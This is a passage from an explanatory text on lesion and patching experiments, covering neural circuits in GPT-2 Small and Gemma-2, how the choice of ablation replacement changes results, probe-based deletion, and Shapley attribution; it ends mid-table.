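Jonas and Kording warn against generalising too freely from chips to brains. Still, most of the differences they list should make the chip easier to study than a brain. The chip is deterministic, in their analysis it has only one type of transistor, and the simulation lets an experimenter control every part. A method that fails under these conditions needs further justification before anyone trusts it on a brain.

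Recording activity without damaging the chip was not obviously better. Jonas and Kording found five transistors whose switching closely tracked the brightness of the latest pixel, although none of them was directly involved in setting it. They also tested whether past activity in one region of the chip helped to predict later activity in another. This test correctly showed that the registers influenced the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic, but for Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers.

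The lesion experiment supports only the first of the four grades of structural claim, the one about which parts matter. Each of about 1,945 transistors is necessary for starting at least one of the three games, in that the game does not start if the transistor is stuck on. The experiment provides no evidence about which transistors depend on which, because Jonas and Kording scored only whether a picture appeared. They could have recorded how each lesion changed the rest of the chip, as Lee's group did for the variables in a program. The wiring map already showed which dependencies were possible, but such recordings would have shown which ones made a difference during a game.

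The third grade, what each part computes, was even harder to infer. Three games allow only eight combinations of success and failure, and 89% of the transistors fell into two of them, so a transistor in the adder and one in the decoder could easily have the same result.

For comparison, a program could add every possible pair of eight-digit binary numbers, which makes 65,536 sums. If damage removes the carry out of the fourth column from the right, exactly 30,720 answers are wrong, all of them sums in which the last four digits of each number, read as binary numbers, add up to 16 or more. An investigator who noticed this pattern could work out that the damage affects a carry and which column it comes from.

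Someone would first have to suspect that the chip contains an adder, and Jonas and Kording concede that they could have searched for one if they had started with that theory. Even then, the errors would not fully identify the damaged part, because the same 30,720 sums would be wrong if the fourth column sent its carry correctly and the fifth column failed to add it.

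## How are the parts of a neural network perturbed, and what has that shown?

Researchers can read and overwrite every number inside a trained neural network, just as Jonas and Kording could in their simulated chip. But engineers had designed the chip, so Jonas and Kording could check their experiments against its textbook description. Nobody designs the inner workings of a language model. Training adjusts the model's *parameters*, the numbers that govern its computation, to improve its predictions, but doesn't produce a description of how the finished model works.

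### A program that never had source code

In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah (2022) compares studying a neural network to reverse-engineering a compiled program. Programmers write source code with named variables, and a compiler turns it into a binary file that a machine can run but people can barely read. The network's parameters correspond to the binary, its architecture to the machine that runs it, and its *activations* (the values it computes on a particular input) to the contents of the program's memory.

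The analogy is incomplete, as Olah (2023) explained in *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, because training produces the parameters directly, without source code. Researchers therefore have no original to recover, unlike someone trying to reconstruct a program's lost source. They have to judge a proposed description by how well it predicts the network's behavior, including when they perturb it.

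Researchers who perturb a neural network have to decide what counts as a component. A programmer's variable usually has its own place in memory, but a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Studies that trace a whole behaviour through a language model typically work with larger parts, called attention heads and MLPs.

### What the parts of a transformer do

A language model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Most language models are *transformers*. At each position in the text, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers called the *residual stream*. Every layer reads this list and adds its own results to it:

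new stream = old stream + outputs of the attention heads + output of the MLP

An attention head moves information between positions. It compares a *query* from the current position with a *key* from each earlier one, and the match determines how strongly it *attends* to that position. It then adds information from the positions it attends to, called *values*, to the stream at the current position. An *MLP* (multilayer perceptron) transforms each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into *logits*, one score for each possible next token, where a higher score means a higher probability.

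Each part adds its output to a shared stream, so a researcher can replace one head's contribution without directly changing the rest of the sum. Later layers then take the altered stream as input, so their outputs can change too.

### Ablation, activation patching and path patching

A researcher can test whether a behaviour needs a component by ablating it, which means replacing its output with another value during a run. The later layers then compute from the replacement value. *Unboxing the Black Box* warns that using zero as the replacement can cause disruptions that never occur in the intact model.

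*Activation patching* uses a value from another run instead. The researcher picks a clean input, on which the model shows the behaviour, and a corrupted input, which lacks the information the behaviour depends on. The experiment takes three runs:

1. Run the model on the clean input and save its activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted input and save those activations too.
3. Repeat one of the runs, but overwrite one component's activation with its value from the other run.

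The third run can go in either direction. *Denoising* restores a clean value in the corrupted run, which tests whether that value is enough to bring the behaviour back. *Noising* inserts a corrupted value into the clean run, which tests whether the behaviour can do without the clean one. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes denoising as a test of sufficiency and noising as a test of necessity.

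Patching in the two directions can give different results. In the toy program, the value of a was sufficient for the output 1 but not necessary, so a researcher who tried only noising would miss line 1. Each patch requires another run of the model, so researchers sometimes estimate the effects with gradients instead.

Neither direction reveals how a component's effect reaches the output. A head may change the logits directly, or it may change what a later head attends to. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced *path patching* to separate these routes. It tests the connection from a sender, such as one head, to a receiver, such as the queries of a later head:

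1. Run the model on the original input and on a second input, and save the activations.
2. Run the original input again with every head frozen at its original output, except the sender, which gets its output from the second input. Let the MLPs recompute.
3. Record the value that the receiver would now take.
4. Run the original input once more, overwriting only the receiver with the recorded value and letting everything after it respond.
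5. Compare the output with that of the intact model.

Freezing the other heads blocks every route from the sender to the receiver that passes through another head. Lee's group used the same idea to measure a direct effect in a program, holding the target's other parents fixed.

In the toy program, x1 affects the output through both line 1 and line 2. Changing x1 from 1 to 0 on the input 1 1 0 changes the output, but making that change only in line 1 does not, because line 2 still uses the old value. Path patching can therefore find no effect along either route alone, even though changing both together changes the output.

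### How GPT-2 Small picks the right name

Wang's team used these methods on GPT-2 Small, a 2019 transformer with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. They gave it unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right next word is "Mary". A simple algorithm can solve the task by finding the names, discarding the one that appears twice, and outputting the other. The team proposed that the model's heads carry out these steps.

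They measured success by the *logit difference*, the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other name. It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and a difference of that size makes the correct name about 35 times as likely as the other. The correct name had the higher logit in 99.3% of cases. But these figures compare only the two names, and the correct name's average probability was just 49%. The model may sometimes favor a different word altogether, which may explain why *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which still uses the task as a benchmark, reports an accuracy of only 79.7% for the same model.

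For the second input, Wang and colleagues used the same kind of sentence with three unrelated names, which keeps the grammar but removes any clue about which name should come next. They then worked backwards from the output.

Path patching from each head directly to the logits identified three heads whose replacement sharply reduced the logit difference. These heads mostly attended to the correct name. To test whether they copied it, the team calculated what each head would output if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens over 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The team called them *name mover heads*. The patching showed that these heads matter, but the evidence that they copy names comes from the second test.

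The team next investigated why the name movers attend to Mary and not John. Path patching to their queries identified four heads in layers 7 and 8. When the team replaced the outputs of all four along this route, the name movers attended less to Mary and more to the first "John". The team called the four *S-inhibition heads*, where S stands for the subject, John.

The S-inhibition heads could be passing on the repeated name itself or the place where it first appeared. Wang and colleagues used activation patching to distinguish the two possibilities. They ran the model on the original sentence but replaced these heads' outputs with those from sentences in which the names were rearranged.

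| Sentence supplying the heads' outputs | Repeated name | Its first position | Logit difference, Mary minus John |
|---|---|---|---|
| When Mary and John…, John gave… (original) | John | second | 3.55 |
| When John and Mary…, Mary gave… | Mary | second | 1.77 |
| When John and Mary…, John gave… | John | first | −0.99 |
| When Mary and John…, Mary gave… | Mary | first | −3.16 |

Both kinds of information matter, but position matters more. The results roughly fit 2.31P + 0.99N, where P is 1 if the position matches the original sentence and −1 if it is reversed. N is defined the same way for the name, but is 0 if the name is unrelated. In the last row, the model favours John almost as strongly as it originally favoured Mary. Many kinds of damage could have weakened the preference for Mary, but a reversal is what we would expect if these heads carry information about which name to rule out.

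The S-inhibition heads mostly attend to the second "John", so they must get the position of the first from other heads. By path patching to the S-inhibition heads' values, the team found four such heads. Two attend from the second "John" to the first, and the team called them *duplicate token heads*. The other two are *induction heads*, a known type that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and attends to the token after it, in this case the word after the first "John". They rely on two *previous token heads*, which the team found by path patching to the induction heads' keys.

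Wang and colleagues then patched in the outputs of the duplicate token and induction heads from sentences with the names in different positions. This reduced the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Patching from sentences with different names in the same positions had less than 8% of that effect, so these heads supply the position, not the name. How the heads encode the position is less clear, because the team ran out of time for some checks.

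### Testing a proposed circuit

In a graph of a network, the nodes are its components and the edges are the routes by which one component's output reaches another. A *circuit* is a subset of this graph that researchers propose as the mechanism of one behaviour. The circuit that Wang and colleagues proposed has 26 heads. Eight of these are backups that perform the name movers' function only when those heads are ablated, and two make the correct answer less likely.

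To run a circuit on its own, the team replaced the output of every head outside it with an average. They then measured *faithfulness*, or how closely the circuit's output matches the whole model's, as |F(M) − F(C)|, where F(M) is the whole model's average logit difference and F(C) is the circuit's. The gap was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the whole model's average logit difference of 3.56.

A faithful circuit can leave out parts that the model uses. If we propose lines 1, 3 and 4 of the toy program as the circuit and hold b at 0, all eight outputs are correct, even though the circuit omits line 2. Wang's team used a similar example, with two identical subcircuits joined by an OR, to motivate two further criteria.

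*Completeness* requires the circuit and the whole model to behave similarly when the same parts are removed from both. For every subset K of the circuit, |F(C without K) − F(M without K)| should be small. In the toy program, F can be the number of correct outputs and K can be line 1. Removing line 1 from both leaves the proposed circuit with six correct outputs and the whole program with all eight, so the circuit is incomplete.

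*Minimality* requires that, for each component v of the circuit C, there is a set K of other components for which |F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)| is large. If the circuit contains all four lines, line 1 passes because removing it after line 2 reduces the score from eight to six. In the rival program, whose fourth line computes x1 AND x2 itself, line 1 makes no difference for any K. Minimality therefore distinguishes two programs with identical single-knockout tables.

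In GPT-2 Small, every head passed the minimality test, though some changed the logit difference by only about 1% of its original value. The circuit did well on the completeness test when the team removed random subsets or whole groups of heads, but a search for the worst case found a set K that produced a gap of 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. A smaller circuit without the backup and opposing heads had a faithfulness gap of only 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit. Random and group removals easily showed that the smaller circuit was incomplete, so choosing circuits by faithfulness alone would have favoured the less complete one.

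The circuit also includes only attention heads. The team left the MLPs intact in all these tests, although the model could not do the task when they removed every MLP after the first layer.

Their account led to a successful prediction. If the model works by detecting which name is repeated, then repeating the correct name as well should cause errors. The team inserted sentences like "Mary had a good day" before the final one, and the model then gave the wrong name a higher probability than the correct one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. The rate was only 0.4% when the added sentence mentioned the wrong name instead, so the errors did not come simply from adding a sentence. They admit that someone could have found this weakness without knowing the circuit.

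Tracing a circuit by hand is slow, so researchers have automated much of it. Bayat Makou and colleagues explain that one method, ACDC, repeatedly removes the connections whose patching affects the output least. This is much like observation-based slicing, which removes lines of code instead of connections.

### Making a model forget to add one

Ablation is more informative when the damaged model gives a recognisable wrong answer. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) studied prompts such as "1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3=?". A model that follows the pattern answers 7, while one that uses ordinary addition answers 6.

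The main experiments used Gemma-2 (9B), a model with 42 layers of 16 heads each. The team first applied path patching to prompts with four worked examples, using matching prompts with ordinary sums as the second input. They found three groups of heads:

- Eight *previous token heads* attend from each example's answer to the equals sign before it. The team thinks they register the mismatch between the expected answer and the one given.
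- Six *function induction heads* attend from the final equals sign to the earlier answers. The team thinks they carry the "+1" over to the new sum.
- Four *consolidation heads* in the last two layers seem to help settle the final answer.

The ablation test targeted six function induction heads: 39.7, 39.12, 36.7, 32.1, 32.6 and 25.13, where the first number is the layer. It used 100 prompts, each with 16 worked examples and numbers from 0 to 9. The intact model gave the off-by-one answer 86% of the time, a share the team calls contrast accuracy. When the team replaced the six heads' outputs with those from the matching ordinary prompt, contrast accuracy fell to 0% and base accuracy, the share of answers correct as ordinary sums, rose to 100%. Replacing the outputs of six randomly chosen heads had little effect.

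The damaged model still got every ordinary sum right, whereas guessing among the ten digits would succeed only about one time in ten. It could therefore still read the numbers, add them and write a digit, but it had lost the extra step. The fall to 0% alone would have shown only that the off-by-one answer depends on these heads, because damage to reading, adding or writing could have caused the same fall. Jonas and Kording had no comparable evidence of what still worked when a game failed to start.

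Ye and colleagues got the same 0% and 100% with zero ablation and with *mean ablation*, which used each head's average output over 100 ordinary sums. Zeros carry no information about any particular sum, so the rest of the model must have produced the ordinary answers itself. The earlier replacement values could have supplied those answers, because they came from ordinary sums and most of these heads also help promote the correct answer in ordinary addition.

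The wrong answer shows that the six function induction heads help the model get from the worked examples to the "+1", but not which step they perform. A model that ignored the examples would also fall back on ordinary addition. Removing all the previous token heads also pushed the model back towards ordinary addition, although the team assigns those heads a different job.

To find out what the heads contribute, the team added their outputs to a run on a neutral prompt such as "2=2, 3=?", where the model would normally answer 3. They recorded how this changed the logit of every digit, for each possible input digit x. Head 39.7 promoted x + 1, while head 32.1 promoted all digits greater than x. Three other heads had weaker effects, and one of them, 24.9, suppressed x itself. Together, the outputs of all nine heads had roughly the effect of adding one. This tests sufficiency and supports a claim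 about what the heads compute, which is the third grade of structural claim.

The heads also respond to shifts other than "+1". When the examples were off by two, the heads' effects changed to match, and head 25.13 seemed to specialise in shifts of two. Ablating the same six heads also disrupted other tasks that add a shift to a familiar step. One was addition in base 8, where 25 + 16 is 43 because each column carries at 8 instead of 10. On 300 such problems, the ablated model never adjusted any digit of the ordinary base-10 answer.

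The evidence for the whole circuit is weaker than the evidence for these six heads. By the team's measure, the circuit recovered 78.4% of the shift from ordinary to off-by-one answers. In the intact model, the two answers score equally at about 85% of that shift, so the circuit still scored the ordinary sum slightly higher on average. Adding six more heads found in a later search raised the recovery to 89%, enough for the off-by-one answer to score higher.

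## How far does the result depend on what replaces the part?

We knocked out lines of the toy program by replacing their values with 0, which gave line 1 a score of 0 out of 8. If we hold a at 1 instead, (a OR b) is always 1, and the output changes on the six inputs where x1 and x2 are not both 1.

We can also copy *a* from a run on an input drawn at random from all eight. The output then changes only if *a* should be 0, as it should for 6 of the 8 inputs, and the draw supplies a 1, as it does 2 times in 8. The chance of both is 6/8 × 2/8 = 3/16, so on average 1.5 of the 8 outputs change.

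| Replacement value | Line 1 (a): outputs changed | Line 3 (c): outputs changed |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Always 1 | 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Value from a random input | 1.5 of 8 on average | 4 of 8 on average |

Line 1 looks idle, vital or minor depending on the replacement, although the program is the same. Line 3 always scores 4, because XOR passes on every change in c. An investigator who tried only 0 as the replacement couldn't tell that line 3's score was much more dependable than line 1's.

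Line 1 is a problem because a and b are always equal in a normal run. Setting a to 1 while b is 0 gives line 4 a combination of inputs that never otherwise occurs. The mutation tests showed that changing the OR in line 4 to AND does not affect any normal output. But in that version, holding a at 0 changes two outputs and holding it at 1 changes none. The scores for a therefore partly measure how line 4 handles unequal values of a and b, which never occur in normal use.

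Researchers call such states *off-distribution*, meaning outside the range of states that occur in normal runs. Copying the value of a from a real run can still produce one, because a = 1 occurs in some runs but never alongside b = 0.

### Zeros, averages and borrowed values

In a neural network, a component's output is a long list of numbers, and no particular list represents the component's absence. Suppose one of these numbers lies between 9 and 11 in every normal run. Zero ablation sets it to 0, far outside the range the later layers normally receive. Mean ablation might set it to 10, and *resampling*, which uses the value from a run on another input, might set it to 10.7.

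Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, explain that replacing a part's output with an average or a value borrowed from another input removes only the information that varies between inputs. Replacing it with zeros also removes the information that stays constant. Zeros and random noise, another common replacement, can push a model well outside its normal states.

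An average can also be a value that never occurs. If a number is −10 on half the inputs and 10 on the rest, its average is 0. In the toy program, the average of c is 1/2. If we write p XOR q as p + q − 2pq so that it accepts fractions, setting c to 1/2 makes the output 1/2 on every input. Resampling uses only values that do occur, but the new value may not fit the rest of the run, as with a and b.

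Miller and colleagues show how much the choice of replacement can matter in a tiny transformer compiled from a known program. At each position in a text, the transformer calculates the share of characters so far that are x's. One attention head needs each character's position, which it gets through a connection from the input. Positions are the same for every input, so resampling replaces this information with an identical copy, and the connection seems unnecessary. The connection becomes essential under zero ablation, which deletes the information.

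Earlier researchers tested three automated search methods that relied on resampling, but judged them against the circuit needed under zero ablation. The methods seemed to make mistakes. When Miller's group judged them against the circuit needed under resampling, all three recovered it perfectly.

Both circuits are correct, but they explain different things. For GPT-2 Small's task of choosing between Mary and John, Miller and colleagues recommend zero ablation to researchers who want to include whatever makes the model output a name at all. Mean ablation suits researchers who take the output of a name for granted and want to know how the model picks the right one.

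The choice of replacement also affects how good a circuit appears. Wang and colleagues' circuit for this task kept 87% of the model's logit difference under mean ablation. Miller's group varied the replacement, whether it applied to whole components or to single connections, and which words it covered. The same circuit scored above 100% under some combinations and below 0% under others.

### When a better circuit gets a lower score

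Changing the replacement can even reverse which of two circuits gives more correct outputs. In the toy program, suppose the first circuit keeps lines 2, 3 and 4, and the second keeps lines 1, 2 and 4. If we hold the missing line at 0, the first circuit gives eight correct outputs and the second gives four. If we hold it at 1, the first gives two and the second still gives four.

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, looked for such reversals in language models. They started from published circuits and repeatedly swapped some of the parts for others, which produced many circuits of equal size. They then compared these in pairs, using two measures:

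- The faithfulness score is higher the closer a circuit's output probabilities are to the whole model's. They calculated it on 100 prompts, with the parts outside the circuit replaced in one of the three ways.
- The yardstick is how often the circuit gives the same answer as the whole model on 100 other prompts. For the Greater-Than task, in which the model completes a year that must be later than a given one, it is how often the circuit's year is in fact later.

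They counted an error whenever the score preferred the circuit that did worse on the yardstick.

| Task | Resampling | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right name | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Greater-Than | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| Completing Python documentation | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
| Forming acronyms | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |

On the Greater-Than task, choosing between circuits by their scores under zero ablation was slightly less accurate than choosing at random. When the choice was wrong, the chosen circuit did 25.5 percentage points worse than the other on average, compared with 1.2 points under resampling. But on the name task, replacing parts with average values caused more errors than replacing them with zero.

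Errors were more common among circuits found by four automated search methods. Even under resampling, the score ranked the worse circuit higher in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method. In most of these pairs, the two circuits probably performed about equally well. The average loss was between 0.9 and 2 points, and with only three borrowed runs for each of the 100 test prompts, one point is about three answers in 300. The two measures can also disagree without any off-distribution effect, because a small change in probabilities can flip an answer while a larger one leaves it unchanged.

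A bigger difficulty is that the standard for judging the scores also depends on a replacement. To find out what answers a circuit gives, Geng's group had to replace everything outside it, and they always used resampling. Scores that used resampling therefore tested the circuit under the same kind of replacement as the standard, but scores that used zeros did not. The rise from 4.4% to 53.4% shows that zeros and resampled values rank the circuits differently, but it can't show which ranking is right. If the standard had used zeros, the resampling scores might have looked faulty.

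Geng and colleagues have some evidence for their measure. In ten small models with known mechanisms, the correct circuits scored at least 97% on it, and circuits generally scored lower as more of their original parts were swapped out. But the published circuit for Python documentation matched the whole model's answers only 34% of the time. They also acknowledge that a circuit can match the answers without being the mechanism that produces them. So the study gives good evidence that the choice of replacement can determine which circuit comes out best, but weaker evidence that resampling picks the right one.

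To find out why the errors happen, the researchers selected 100 that had persisted on new prompts. They restored some of the model's normal signals in the connections outside each pair of circuits, trying up to 50 combinations per pair. In 96 cases, at least one combination reversed the error both on the prompts used for the search and on held-out prompts. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections was enough.

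This supports their explanation that the replaced signals had disturbed the parts still running. However, with 50 attempts at a two-way choice, some reversals could be luck, even though each had to hold on new prompts. It would help to know how often the same procedure makes a correct ranking wrong. As Geng and colleagues note, the restored signals may also supply information that the circuit would not compute itself.

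### Deleting one direction is not deleting the information

Replacing a whole component is often too crude, because one list of activations can hold many kinds of information. Researchers therefore train a *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts one fact from the list, such as whether the input so far contains an odd number of 1s. The probe computes a weighted sum of the activations, and the weights define a direction in the space of all possible lists. Researchers then set the activations' position along that direction to zero. If the model still does its task, they may conclude that it did not need the fact.

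Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, tested whether a deletion had removed the information from a network's activations by training a new probe on the altered activations. The small networks he used tracked bracket depth, sequences of rearrangements, or whether a count was odd or even. In 58 of the 60 networks, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original probe's, so the information was still there and the deletion had only disabled one way of reading it.

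Jiang explains this with a network that stores a bit y twice, as (y, y). A probe may read the first copy. Deleting that copy leaves (0, y), from which a new probe can read y perfectly. The network's performance collapses if the rest of the network uses the first copy, and doesn't change if it uses the second. Neither result shows whether the network needs y. Lines 1 and 2 of the toy program are such a pair.

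He proposes deleting directions until no probe can read the fact:

1. Train a probe and delete its direction.
2. Train a new probe on what remains and delete its direction too.
3. Repeat until a new probe does no better than chance.
4. Delete all these directions, which together span a *subspace*, while the network runs.
5. Compare the damage with that from deleting a random subspace with the same number of directions.

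Earlier researchers had used repeated deletion to test whether a model needs some information. Jiang added, among other things, the random comparison. Without it, a large drop could mean only that deleting many directions, whichever they are, harms the model.

On the counting and rearrangement tasks, deleting one direction had removed at most 4.9% of the networks' accuracy above chance. Deleting the whole subspace removed between 78% and 98% in nine of the ten combinations of task and network type, while deleting random subspaces of equal size removed no more than 4%. The earlier results near zero had therefore wrongly suggested that the information was not needed.

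The comparison was less clear for bracket depth because the procedure reached its limit of 100 directions in layers that had only 128, and deleting 100 random directions was also very harmful. With 32 directions deleted, the transformer lost 83% of its accuracy above chance when they came from the probe's subspace and 4% when they were random. An LSTM, an older type of network, lost 57% and 28%, which is much weaker evidence.

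A random subspace has as many directions as the one the probes find, but may carry less activity. Jiang checked this for single directions, and random directions with similar variation did almost no damage. The same comparison for whole subspaces would strengthen his result. His test also covers only information that a linear probe can read. In two larger pretrained models, only 4 of 16 deletions brought the probes down to chance before reaching the limit of 256 directions.

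### Changing the answer through an unused route

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, found a different problem with patching along directions. A patch can change the output as expected by activating a pathway that is normally inactive in the model.

In their example, a network turns its input x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x). Its output is twice the second value plus the third, so it equals x. The third value carries the input to the output. The first has no effect on the output, and the second would affect it if it weren't always 0.

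Suppose the network runs on input 1, which gives the values (1, 0, 1), and we patch in information from a run on input 5, which gives (5, 0, 5). We patch only along the direction halfway between the first and second axes, so the sum of the first two values must rise from 1 to 5. The patch adds 2 to each, which gives (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The network now behaves as if its input were 5, although neither of the values we changed contributes to the output in a normal run.

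Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small on the name task. They trained a direction so that patching along it would change the model's answer as if the order of the two names had changed. They did this both inside the MLP of layer 8, which Wang's team had not found to matter much, and in the residual stream after that layer. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name: 0% means the preference did not change, 100% means it disappeared, and a negative figure means it grew stronger.

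| What the patch replaced | Inside the MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole set of activations | −8% | 123.6% |

The disconnected part of the MLP direction is the part that cannot affect the MLP's output. If the model really uses the direction, removing this part should make little difference, but doing so eliminated most of the effect. Makelov's group called such results an "interpretability illusion". They also replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers and still found directions that worked, which suggests that training had not put the information there for the model to use.

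Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, objected to the label "illusion" and to the evidence for it. They think these directions reflect how networks actually spread information across their activations. They also consider the 46.7% effect a failure to find anything, because it changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases. Makelov's group had already argued that the effect is large for one component, since three with the same effect would change the answer.

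Wu and colleagues also argued that the test rejects good directions. In the three-value network, the third value carries the input, but when they removed the disconnected part of its direction, patching from 5 into 1 gave only 1.8.

But that figure depends on patching with a shortened vector. Makelov's group defined patching along a direction using a vector of length 1. If we stretch the remaining part back to length 1, the patched values are (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5, the full effect. The misleading direction also passes the test, because its connected part points the same way. The small network therefore illustrates how an unused route can produce the right answer, but we can't use it to tell whether the test detects such a route.

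A successful patch along some direction doesn't by itself show that the model uses that direction. This is Makelov's main point, and the dispute doesn't change it. Whether the MLP direction in GPT-2 Small is unused is harder to settle. Makelov and colleagues admit that the MLP could contain two real effects that cancel, but they think this is less likely.

### Controls for the next experiment

The simplest control is to repeat an experiment with a different replacement. Ye's team did this for their six heads and got the same result each time. In the toy program, this control would confirm the score for c and show that the score for a depends on the replacement.

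A value borrowed from another input is more informative if that input differs from the original only in the information under test, as in the rearranged sentences that Wang's team used. After a deletion, researchers can use a new probe to check whether the information is gone, and make a random deletion of the same size to estimate how much damage to expect regardless of what is deleted.

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) recommends comparing the effect of patching a learned direction with the effect of patching the whole state at the same place. To a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. If patching the whole state moves the output by 1 and patching one direction moves it by 3, patching the rest must move it by about −2. The direction's larger effect is therefore not evidence that it isolates the information better.

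In a small language model classifying film reviews, Tanyel and Ayvaz trained a direction to make the new answer as likely as possible. Replacing the state's component along that direction moved the answer three times as far as replacing the whole state. Across fourteen models, training directions to match the whole state's effect instead removed most of the excess. But an excess doesn't prove that a direction is unused, since the residual-stream direction that Makelov's group considered genuine also had a larger effect than the whole state (140.7% against 123.6%).

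Researchers should also report how much results vary between inputs. Miller and colleagues found that the name circuit reproduced the model's logit difference well on average but poorly on many individual sentences, with a few scores in the tens of thousands of percent. Wang's team had averaged the logit differences before calculating the percentage. Calculating a percentage for each sentence and then averaging gave the same circuit a substantially higher score.

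## What happens when parts duplicate or oppose one another?

In the toy program, losing line 1 or line 2 alone changes nothing, but losing both changes two of the eight outputs. The *interaction* between two parts measures this kind of difference. It compares the damage from removing them together with the damage from removing each alone:

J(i, j) = D(i and j) − D(i) − D(j)

Here D is the damage, which for the toy program is the number of outputs that change. We can work out J for three pairs of parts, counting the input bits x1 and x2 as parts.

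| Parts set to 0 | First alone | Second alone | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | 0 | 0 | 2 | +2 |
| a and c | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| x1 and x2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | −2 |

The interaction of a and b is positive because each makes up for the loss of the other. For a and c it is zero, so their separate effects add up. The input bits have a negative interaction because the AND depends on both, so once one is gone, losing the other does no further harm. Researchers call parts that work only together *synergistic*.

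### Dividing the credit

An investigator may also want one score per part that doesn't drop to zero whenever the part has a duplicate. The *Shapley value*, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, provides one. We start with every part knocked out, restore the parts one at a time, and credit each with the improvement it brings. We then average over every possible order:

φ(i) = (1/n!) × Σ [v(S and i) − v(S)]

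The sum runs over all n! orders of the n parts, S is the set of parts restored before i, and v is the program's score with only those parts working.

Suppose we leave line 3 alone and use accuracy as the score. With a and b both knocked out, the toy program gets 6 of 8 outputs right. Restoring either line raises this to 8 of 8, so we credit 2/8 to the line we restore first and nothing to the other. Each line comes first in one of the two possible orders, so averaging over them gives a and b 1/8 each.

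These values change if we count line 3 as a part too. Then a and b get 1/24 each and c gets 5/12. While c is missing, restoring a corrects the output for 1 1 0 but makes the output for 1 1 1 wrong, so a gets credit only if c has already been restored and b has not, which happens in one of the six orders. A Shapley value therefore depends on which parts we include, just as a sensitivity depends on the inputs.

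Shapley values do at least treat duplicates sensibly. *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, which applied them to every neuron and connection of a small network, lists the rules they obey. Two interchangeable parts get equal credit, and a part that never contributes gets none. In the rival program, whose fourth line computes the AND itself, lines 1 and 2 both get 0.

*Localization of Function via Lesion Analysis* (Aharonov-Barki, Segev and colleagues, 2003) concluded that studying even simple neuronal systems requires experiments with several lesions at once. *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks* (Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues, 2004) then proposed using Shapley values to analyse those experiments.

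Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues (2005), in *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments*, applied the idea to a roundworm that finds food by following chemicals. Other researchers had used a laser to destroy different combinations of eight pairs of its sensory neurons. They had tried 31 of the 256 possible combinations, so Kaufman's group trained a statistical model to predict the worms' performance for the rest. On experiments left out of its training, the model explained 65% to 80% of the variation in performance.

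One pair of neurons, ASE, contributed most to finding all four chemicals. Another pair, ASH, had a negative contribution, so on average the worms did better without it. ASE also contributed less when ASH was intact, at least for three of the chemicals. Kaufman and colleagues measure contributions instead of damage, so their interaction has the opposite sign to J. It is negative both for duplicates and for pairs like ASE and ASH that suppress each other, so an investigator can't tell from the sign alone whether two parts do the same job or work against each other.

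The other difficulty is the amount of computation required. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, which make 10,296 pairs, 487,344 triples and about 2 × 10^43 combinations of every size. Researchers can avoid testing most of these by removing parts one at a time in randomly chosen orders and averaging the results. *A general framework for characterizing optimal communication in brain networks* used 1,000 orders for each brain region and got practically the same values with 10,000. For GPT-2 Small, 1,000 orders would require testing about 144,000 damaged versions of the model, each on a whole set of inputs.

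That is possible for a small model, but the results may be hard to interpret. When we restore a given head, half of the other heads are still missing on average. A network this damaged is far outside its normal states, so a head's value would partly reflect what it does in a model that barely works.

### Looking for planted pairs

Testing only some of the pairs takes less work, but it may miss the ones that matter. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (Tomaszewski, 2026) measures how much a limited number of lesions can reveal. The paper is mainly about whether a network could learn to predict the effects of damage to itself, but its first experiment is a useful test of lesion methods because Tomaszewski built the networks and knew what every part did.

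Each network had 24 components. Three were critical, six formed three redundant pairs and another six formed three synergistic pairs. The remaining nine included spare copies, weak components and some that did nothing. Tomaszewski built 20 such networks and allowed 88 experiments on each:

- 24 lesions of single components, which covered all of them.
- 56 lesions of pairs, out of a possible 276.
- 8 substitutions, in which one component took another's place.

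A program chose the pairs without information about the components' roles. It picked some pairs at random but favoured components that had similar connections, were active together or had caused a lot of damage when removed alone. In every network, Tomaszewski excluded one redundant and one synergistic pair from the experiments. A statistical model trained on the lesion results then predicted the effects of untested lesions.

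Single lesions identified the critical components perfectly, and so did simpler methods that used only the size of a component's weights. The pairs were a harder test. Tomaszewski scored each method by *average precision*, which is 1 if the method ranks every true pair above all the others.

| Method | Redundant pairs | Synergistic pairs |
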